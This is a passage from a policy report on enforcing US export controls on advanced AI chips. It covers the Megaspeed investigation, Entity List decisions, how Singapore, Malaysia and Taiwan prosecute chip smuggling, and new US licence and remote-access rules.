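Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors guard against the alleged Supermicro method by comparing the credentials of the people they meet with a list submitted in advance, looking for tampering with labels, and confirming that the equipment works. One way to confirm that it works is to have each sampled server display its chips' identifiers and run a heavy calculation that the auditor supplies. If 100 eight-chip H100 servers start at once, the site's electricity use should rise by up to 1 megawatt, a load that empty cases can't produce. Running all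 the servers at the same time also prevents a customer from moving a few working machines between racks to have them counted more than once.

The company has to repeat the test periodically, without much notice. Visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. A live video tour costs less but is easier to stage. They also propose asking a customer at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip, which the customer would find hard to do if the chip were already in China. The interruption would annoy genuine customers, so a supplier would need to write this requirement into the contract and provide a replacement chip.

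### Complaints about unclear rules and less official help

Companies and their lawyers complain that BIS is raising penalties without making the rules easier to follow. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty On Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test* points out that BIS rejected Applied Materials' way of deciding where a product comes from but gave no clear standard to replace it.

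The complaint is stronger for rented computing power. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. In November 2026 it said that a 2023 control had covered some of these arrangements all along. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". A company that relied on the old advice has a fair grievance if BIS now penalises it for that.

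Official help has become scarcer in the same period. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that many BIS activities slowed or paused during 2025 and that experienced officials left. Miller & Chevalier found that public engagement fell and licensing slowed on average, partly because of staff turnover and a government shutdown. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) also describes government training and outreach slowing as penalties rose.

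Torres Trade Law quotes BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that too many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business – not a reason to change behavior". The agency has published detailed guidance on AI chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reports that when BIS confirmed the headquarters test in May 2026, it let data centres keep using chips they may have received without a licence, at least until further notice.

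Kessler's reply applies better to Seagate, which kept selling to Huawei after its competitors had stopped, than to Coastal PVA. Lambda and Coastal can't blame an obscure rule either, since both supplied companies on a public list. But a seminar or a phone call from BIS might have corrected companies like these years earlier, at far less cost than an investigation. Advice wouldn't stop deliberate smugglers, but for other firms, the research on corporate crime gives BIS little reason to think that higher fines can make up for less advice.

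## What does the Megaspeed case show about government supervision?

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became South-East Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips within a few years of its founding in 2023. US agents have been investigating since 2024 whether some of those chips went to China. Prosecutors have announced no charges against the company, and it denies wrongdoing. Critics have directed much of their anger at the Commerce Department, which inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but took another 17 months to put the company on the Entity List.

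### What Megaspeed is and how much it bought

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed began as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Megaspeed supplied Nvidia hardware to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its clients included the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Renting computing power to Chinese customers was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, so the investigation has focused on whether chips physically went to China.

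Megaspeed's ownership could be a separate problem, because the headquarters test would have required suppliers to get a licence if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes 7Road as the parent company. It also includes Nvidia's reply that it had checked and found that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders.

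The best available figure comes from Bloomberg, which found that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. By comparison, the goods in all six criminal smuggling cases together total a little over $3 billion. But Bloomberg's figure covers everything Megaspeed imported, and nobody has shown that any of it was diverted.

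Reuters has since reported a much larger figure, $13.3 billion, based on internal records from 2024 and 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), this total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. It includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it does not measure hardware purchases.

Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes two entries in the records involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system. If that is close to the price of the hardware, Apex may have provided most of the money for machines that it could not have bought itself without a licence. However, both entries changed an existing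 agreement for computing services, and a refundable deposit does not make the customer the owner. The records don't identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China.

### The official timeline

The Commerce and Justice Departments normally don't comment on open investigations, but they made an exception in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The version published by the Department of Justice (2026) gives this sequence:

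- 2024: Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- May 2025: Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
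- After the check: the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement does not give the result of the check or the date of the handover.

US officials had been suspicious for some time before the June inspection. The New York Times reported that an American official visited the data centre of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024 and found some chips still in their boxes. Someone might have been planning to send those chips on to China, or the data centre might just have been unfinished.

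Megaspeed says that Nvidia and the US and Malaysian authorities have all inspected it and found no evidence of diversion, according to RedState's *Commerce Paused Its Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026). Those inspections are some evidence against diversion, but only for the days on which they took place. Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed por el presunto desvío* (2026) reports that the company has also opened an internal investigation and that Huang left on 30 August 2025.

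### Why Commerce agents stopped work

The joint statement leaves out a dispute that The New York Times had reported a week earlier, in *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*. In August 2025, Nvidia asked to meet the Commerce agents on the case, and they declined. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, wrote back that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had given the company permission to contact the agents.

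The email alarmed some of the agents. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* explains that they had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject of the investigation and feared the contact could compromise the case. They forwarded the exchange to Kessler, who replied within hours that they should follow the regulations. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its inquiry and took over the case.

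The Commerce Department says its agents followed proper procedure in the case, and one of its officials said Kessler never told the agents to meet Nvidia or share information. Nvidia's spokesman said the company tells officials what it learns, answers their questions and asks them for guidance.

The order of events doesn't prove that Teter's email caused the handover, and The New York Times did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced it. Prosecutors often have good reason to ask civil investigators to step aside. For example, if two teams interview the same witness, the defence can exploit any differences between the witness's accounts.

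A stronger criticism concerns later shipments. Officials told The New York Times that the unusual handover might have delayed efforts to stop chips from reaching Megaspeed. Criminal investigators look mainly at past conduct, while BIS can block future sales. BIS could have paused its interviews and still restricted Megaspeed's suppliers.

Singapore also received little of the help it requested from US authorities. It held Huang's passport for eight months while seeking that help, according to RedState (2026). The joint statement mentions the joint inspection but does not address this complaint. Huang is now in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, so US and Singaporean investigators may find it hard to question her again.

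### What a "no sell" list can do

Nvidia's "no sell" list is a company decision with no legal force over anyone else. As Legal 500 notes, a supplier can cut off a customer without any official notice, and the customer's name won't appear when other companies screen their buyers against government lists. So a server maker could have checked Megaspeed against those lists in July 2025 and found nothing.

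The joint statement does not say why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it looked into the shipments in 2025 and debunked the claims that chips had gone to China. That may be consistent with the decision to stop selling, because a cautious supplier might drop a customer under investigation without believing it guilty.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. Bloomberg's import figures run until November 2025, which fits his account, but some of those goods could have come from earlier orders. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had not placed new orders recently.

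Megaspeed could also have bought Nvidia chips from other companies. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Reuters also found transactions with Aivres Systems, a Californian manufacturer with ownership links to Inspur. The US government put Inspur itself on the Entity List in 2023. The $804 million order may have come before Nvidia's ban, since the records cover two full years, but it shows why Nvidia would have to impose the ban on server makers and distributors as well as its own sales staff.

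Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked publicly whether Nvidia knew its client and made a serious effort to prevent leakage through shell companies. Nvidia is well placed to investigate a customer because it can ask server makers where its chips went, but it also earns money from the sales, which gives it a reason not to investigate too closely. It still cut Megaspeed off 17 months before the government did. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a seller acting alone can't block every route to its chips than that sellers won't act.

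Investigators also depended on Nvidia's records while they were still deciding whether Nvidia had done anything wrong. In the current criminal cases, the authorities are treating Nvidia as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Nvidia's board has begun to supervise export compliance more directly. In early November 2026 it announced that independent directors would investigate national security concerns involving chief executive Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November. On 17 November the board announced a committee to oversee export compliance. Six days later it reinstated Huang, after President Trump backed his return and senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no national security risk, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed,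 Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

A board committee can question a chief executive about a favoured customer more easily than compliance staff who report to him can. The official assurances are harder to defend, because the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed when the board received them.

### How the government decides on an Entity List listing

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them or change their entries, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2024).

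Under the formal rules, no single department can veto a new listing, but any one can block a company's removal from the list. A mistaken listing may therefore be hard to undo, which gives the committee a reason to be careful.

Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but Commerce had not been in favour (Hindustan Times, *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*). The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee. If the Treasury took part, it, the Pentagon and the State Department would have had three of the five votes, a majority. If it did not, the Pentagon and the State Department would have had two of the four votes and needed Energy's support.

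In practice, Commerce has more power than its single vote suggests. It chairs the committee, and BIS writes and publishes the rule that makes a listing take effect. Bessent's explanation was that Commerce "has the pen". But under the EAR's procedures, the committee is to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, and a dissatisfied department can appeal, ultimately to the president. Bessent did not explain whether the other departments had forced a vote or appealed. If they did neither, they share some of the responsibility for the delay.

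### Why might a listing wait?

Investigators may want to keep a company off the list while they build a criminal case. A listing is public, so it warns suspects, who might destroy evidence, move the chips or stop using phones that agents are monitoring. Keeping the company off the list can also let agents follow the next shipment and identify the buyer in China.

By the summer of 2025 this argument was much weaker in Megaspeed's case, because the company already knew about the investigation. BIS agents had visited it and questioned its chief executive. The press reported the inquiry that October. BIS could also have restricted sales without a public announcement, by sending is-informed letters to Nvidia and the server makers.

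Commerce may have doubted the evidence, but a listing does not require proof of a violation. The rule that BIS eventually issued cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not claim diversion had taken place.

Trade policy is another possible explanation. Before Megaspeed, BIS had not added any companies to the list since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration was holding back listings for more than 100 companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. This makes it less likely that Commerce singled out Megaspeed for protection. But it doesn't explain why BIS didn't list Megaspeed between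 the June 2025 inspection and October, when it was still adding other companies.

BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent's remarks. The criminal investigation was still open, so it did not rule out a listing. The timing suggests that public pressure influenced the decision, though officials may also have had new, unpublished evidence.

### What the listing changes

The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Supplying them with anything subject to the EAR requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. Goods already in transit can still arrive if the transaction is complete within 30 days, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says the subsidiary has never diverted controlled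 chips.

McGuire has criticised the listing for omitting the Footnote 4 designation for foreign-made goods. He argues that Megaspeed can therefore still buy Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. BIS disagrees, and its argument is stronger for advanced chips, which the advanced computing rule already covers. Tom's Hardware sees a possible gap only for less powerful chips.

A new subsidiary could be a more practical way round the listing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. The subsidiary would still need a licence for advanced chips in most of the places where Megaspeed operates. The listing also can't bring back chips Megaspeed already has, although it will make American spare parts harder to get.

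### An enforcement agency inside a trade department

The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports, so officials who block a sale may be working against another of the department's goals. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 November that the department had "delayed action on repeated national security warnings".

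Cantwell also raised possible conflicts of interest. She called the government's 25% charge on certain chips sold to China "a perverse financial incentive" to approve exports. That objection applies to licensed sales and does little to explain the treatment of Megaspeed, because the government loses revenue from the charge if a Chinese buyer gets the chips through Malaysia instead.

Her other concern was Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. It reportedly held a $1.2 billion stake in Nvidia when he was nominated, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. The Hindustan Times cites a New York Times report that the firm's clients include the operator of a planned Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company. These reports give Congress good reason to ask whether Lutnick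 took part in decisions affecting Nvidia, but they don't show that he delayed the Megaspeed listing to benefit his family. His spokesperson declined to comment on Cantwell's letter, and Trump has backed him.

Nobody has published the internal documents that would show why Commerce waited. Bessent's account needs checking because he was shifting blame to a fellow cabinet member, but he specified which departments disagreed, and Commerce has not publicly explained its position. Some power has already moved from Commerce to other parts of the government. According to MeriTalk, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule on remote access.

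Moving BIS out of the Commerce Department would remove the conflict with export promotion, but a separate agency would still answer to a president who may want a trade deal with China. The hold on more than 100 other listings was reportedly part of the administration's China policy, so moving BIS might not have ended it.

### What Congress can do

Congress noticed Megaspeed more than a year before the listing. In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton described the case as "diversion", although nobody had proved that (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about export controls on AI chips (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). A second letter from her cited reports that BIS had "failed to meaningfully update the Entity List" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

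These letters could question Commerce but couldn't make it restrict Megaspeed. Committees have more leverage when they can question officials in person and compare the answers with emails. Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the Commerce investigation, and Nvidia says it is cooperating with Congress. Jensen Huang gave lengthy closed-door testimony to two House committees in early December, as CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026) reports.

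Lutnick has agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee, and in November a US official gave the date as 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026). The most useful questions would be whether the End-User Review Committee ever voted on Megaspeed before November, and whether prosecutors had asked Commerce to hold off on listing the company. Such a request would make the delay look much more reasonable.

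Republican Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. A general deadline like this would stop Commerce from leaving a proposal undecided, but could also expose an undercover investigation. Lawmakers could allow an extension when prosecutors request one in writing, and require BIS to report the extension confidentially to its oversight committees.

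## How do Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan enforce controls?

US export rules apply to an Nvidia server in Malaysia, but American agents have no power to search the building, seize the machine or arrest its owner there. Malaysian officials can do all of this, but only if someone has broken Malaysian law. A dealer in Johor who sends the server to Shanghai without a US licence may therefore commit a serious crime under US law without breaking Malaysian law.

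American prosecutors can charge a foreigner, but they must then wait for the person to travel or request extradition, and extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that both countries treat as a crime. Foreign governments can act against smugglers only under their own laws. Singapore has used laws against fraud, Taiwan has used laws against forgery, and Malaysia has turned to a law on weapons of mass destruction.

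### Singapore: fraud instead of smuggling

Singapore's own export law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follows the lists of four international groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Unlike ECRA, the act sets higher penalties for later convictions (Reed Smith, *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries export controls*). But the American chip rules are unilateral, and Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce such rules (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025).

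In November 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that companies must not use Singapore to get round them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) defends the position by noting that 200 countries could each issue their own controls. This argument is reasonable, because a government that automatically enforced American bans would find it hard to refuse to enforce China's.

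A company that openly declared it was exporting AI servers to China would apparently break no Singaporean export law. But suppliers would refuse to sell to a smuggler who disclosed that destination, so smugglers usually lie about it, and Singapore can prosecute them for lying.

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei and Aaron Woon of the Aperia group of companies, and Li Ming, who allegedly controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. They later charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer.

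The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it ordered. Li allegedly also lied to Supermicro, saying that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. The servers went to Malaysia. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the Singapore government did not know for certain at the time whether they had gone any further.

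Prosecutors valued the transactions at about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under ECRA.

In July 2026 prosecutors added money-laundering charges and charged companies for the first time in the investigation. Wei allegedly put S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth about S$55 million, which the police have barred him from selling. Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told The Straits Times that their clients are contesting all the charges (*Nvidia chips case*).

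A fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court in November. Two companies linked to him had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than US$100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Police allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud. The charge lets prosecutors pursue a later buyer who never lied to a manufacturer. The case now covers five people and six companies, none of which had been convicted when Shi was charged. His next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

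The 917 servers cost at least US$100 million in total, or about $109,000 each, compared with $281,000 for an H100 server in the Earthmade case. The actual average may be higher, but the difference suggests that many of the machines were cheaper models or had less powerful chips. Singapore says only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. That uncertainty would seriously weaken a smuggling case, but a fraud charge depends on what the buyer told the supplier.

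The method works best when the police can easily get evidence of the lie. If Aperia sold servers to Shi's companies, its sales records can show that it was not the end user. The Megaspeed case is harder because the police need to know whether its servers left Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They found insufficient evidence to charge its former chief executive, Alice Huang, over those declarations. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), they warned her for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

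Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips sold through the country. Tham (2026) reports in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won't allow circumvention* that Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there. The rest mostly go straight to other countries.

### Malaysia: a permit rule with a narrow text

Malaysia did not control AI servers until July 2025. Its trade ministry confirmed in June that they were not controlled, after reports that a Chinese company was training AI models on Nvidia servers in the country (The Star, *Miti on the lookout for legal breaches in AI chip probe*, 2025).

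On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would immediately need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The legal text is narrower and relies on the "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the government control unlisted goods that someone might use for weapons of mass destruction. Exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect such a use, and the ministry then decides whether to allow the shipment.

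The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concludes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion need not notify anyone. It was unclear whether the ministry would insist on notice anyway. This is a serious weakness, because a dealer who sends H100 servers to a Chinese internet company can argue that the buyer wants to run a chatbot, and a Malaysian court might agree that no notice was necessary. The ministry would have a stronger legal case if it put the chips on its ordinary list of controlled goods.

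An individual who deliberately breaks the notice requirement faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million. For a company, the maximum fine is RM20 million (about $5 million), roughly the price of 17 H100 servers. Unlike BIS's maximum, Malaysia's doesn't rise with the value of the goods, so it would deter a company moving hundreds of servers much less. Malaysia does not appear to have prosecuted anyone over AI chips.

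Malaysia also lacks basic import records, because importing the chips requires no licence. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers. The request is sensible, since Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for the same kind of record in the Megaspeed case.

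In November Johari announced a plan to make data centres disclose who operates them, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The requirement will cover only chips subject to US controls, according to *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The government expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, but the ministry has already begun to gather information about customers.

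If a site draws much less electricity than its declared chips would need, some of them may be missing. Drawing enough doesn't prove the chips are there, however, because the site could be running ordinary servers instead. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a similar objection from Tom's Hardware, which also noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would visit.

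Many data centres rent out only space and power, and the tenants own the machines. The operator may not know who uses the chips, and confidentiality agreements may stop it from sharing what it knows. According to Johari, some tenants had imported chips into rented space and later re-exported them, and the Digital Ministry is studying whether any existing law covers this. Officials who counted imports would miss these re-exports unless they also compared the count with export records and checked the machines.

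Malaysia's response to the allegations about Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, shows how uncertain the law is. On 12 November Johari said he could not see what law the government would use to investigate the company if it had bought chips for its own use in data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later his ministry said it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country (*Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, The Straits Times).

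After BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centres not to host them, rent them space or provide them with services. This goes further in one respect than the US listing, which restricts the supply of goods subject to the EAR. Malaysia can apparently act quickly through an agency whose investment approvals data centres need, even while ministers are unsure what the criminal law allows.

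### Taiwan: forgery now, an export crime later

Taiwan assembles many AI servers but has not treated sending them to China without permission as a crime, so its prosecutors have had to rely on other offences. In May 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung searched 12 locations and sought to detain three people in the island's first crackdown on chip smuggling, as Taipei Times reports in *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The three allegedly bought Supermicro servers in Taiwan and used false documents to export them to China, Hong Kong and Macau.

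The Taiwanese case involved about 50 servers, according to Jacobs in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling*. It was unclear at the time whether they had reached China. Officials said the case was not directly connected to the American one against Supermicro's co-founder. In August, prosecutors charged nine people with offenses including forgery and breach of trust, and the servers' route reportedly passed through Japan (Hamamoto, 2026).

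Taiwan now plans to make sending restricted AI hardware to China a crime in itself under its Foreign Trade Act. In an interview on 12 October, its economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods. He did not give a starting date, The Straits Times reports in *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal* (2026).

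People who illicitly export AI servers from Taiwan to China would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taiwan announced the penalties after a raid linked to Supermicro. The fine is about a third of the price of one H100 server, so only the prison term is likely to deter anyone. Making an unauthorised shipment a crime even when nobody has forged a document would help more than the penalties, because prosecutors would have less to prove.

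### How the three compare

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is illegal | Lying to suppliers or customs about the end user or destination | Exporting AI chips without notice despite knowing or suspecting a weapons-related use | Forging export documents; unauthorised exports to China once the new controls begin |
| Who checks | Police and Singapore Customs; BIS by agreement | Trade ministry and customs | Prosecutors, in the 2026 case |
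| Maximum prison term | 20 years per fraud charge | 10 years | 5 years under the planned controls |
| AI server cases | Five people and six companies charged | None announced | Nine people charged |

Singapore has the longest potential sentences and has brought the largest case, although it doesn't enforce the American rules. Taiwan's rules will be the closest to the American ones once its new controls begin. Malaysia already has an AI chip rule, but it is the hardest of the three to use because it requires a link to weapons of mass destruction.

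### What each government stands to gain or lose

Malaysia has the most money at risk. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion across all sectors, followed by China and Singapore, with about RM38 billion each. People in the industry estimate that half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

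Malaysia could therefore lose Chinese customers if it enforces controls strictly, or access to American chips if it doesn't. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new US restrictions would reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is a modest loss for an economy growing at about 5%. Losing all access to American chips would presumably reduce growth much more, which may be why a Malaysian minister promised to comply soon after the US rules appeared.

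Singapore promotes itself as a place where companies from every country can do business under predictable laws. Prosecuting fraud fits that policy better than adopting the American controls, because a Chinese company would have little reason to object to a rule against lying to suppliers. Singapore also wants advanced chips for its own companies and government.

Taiwan has promised closer alignment with the US as part of a trade agreement in which Washington lowered tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taipei has a security reason to stay close to Washington and to limit China's computing power. Even so, Taiwan had long been reluctant to copy the US chip controls.

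The United States has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion. Its November 2026 rule mentions import restrictions and Entity List designations as possible responses (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The rule also requires licences for Singapore and Malaysia because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to set the standard for trusted data centres (The Straits Times, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). The two positions are compatible, since goods can still be diverted through a country whose government cooperates. But they leave Singapore with little idea of what it would have to do to have the licence requirement lifted.

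### Who shares what with whom

The United States, Singapore and Malaysia each have only part of the evidence, so a prosecutor may need records from all three to trace a server from factory to final user. American suppliers know what they sold and to whom, Singapore has the declarations of the companies that placed the orders, and Malaysia can find out whether the servers are still there.

Singapore has let BIS inspect on its territory, including at Megaspeed in June 2025, and is working on a mechanism for the United States to do its own enforcement there. It has received less in return, as its complaint about Supermicro's records showed. In April 2026, three weeks after prosecutors in New York announced the Supermicro charges, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that the United States had shared no information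 with it about any Singaporean involvement, although there may have been no such involvement.

Cooperation between Singapore and Malaysia is also hard to assess. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister said Singapore had asked Malaysia where the Aperia servers went. In November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed. Both statements can be true because they concern different cases and police often exchange information informally. But Singapore had also sought information from "destination jurisdictions" in the investigation that includes Megaspeed, and the servers in that investigation went to Malaysia. Either Singapore missed the obvious step of making a formal request to Malaysia, or it made one that apparently never reached Anwar.

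## Will the new rules and tracking tools close the gaps?

Much of the evidence about a diverted server is in a country where BIS can't collect it. The newest American measures are meant to get that evidence from suppliers, data centres, employees and the chips. BIS's rule on remote access has been in force since 19 November 2026. Congress is close to requiring a way of tracking chips abroad, and the Senate has approved rewards for people who report smuggling.

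### Licences for five more countries

Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. BIS decides case by case. It considers the effect on US national security, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review.

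The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* notes that this exempts Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supplier must still send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product and the quantity.

Most of the known smuggling cases involved a declared buyer or a stop in one of these countries. In the Georgia case, for example, the hardware company would have needed a licence to ship 750 servers to Thailand, and BIS itself could have looked for the Thai customer. Company-1 allegedly bought at least $2.4 billion of Supermicro's servers in eighteen months. Prosecutors don't say whether it was in one of the five countries, but if it was, BIS would have received a rapidly growing series of licence applications for those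 orders.

Exporters can lie in a licence application too. The false leases that allegedly satisfied Supermicro's auditor might also have satisfied a licensing officer. The licence requirement does even less to stop people who disguise their shipments, as workers allegedly did by relabelling Nvidia chips "SANDKYAN". Those chips already needed a licence for China, and nobody had applied for one.

Smugglers might also exploit the exception for American companies. Janford Realtor, Hao Global and ALX Solutions were all based in the United States. A similar company could claim to be the end user of servers in Malaysia, and BIS might learn its name only from the next monthly report, after the servers had left.

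### The limit on rented computing power

The other main part of the rule concerns remote access to chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips have been renting them in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure more foreign capacity just before the rule appeared.

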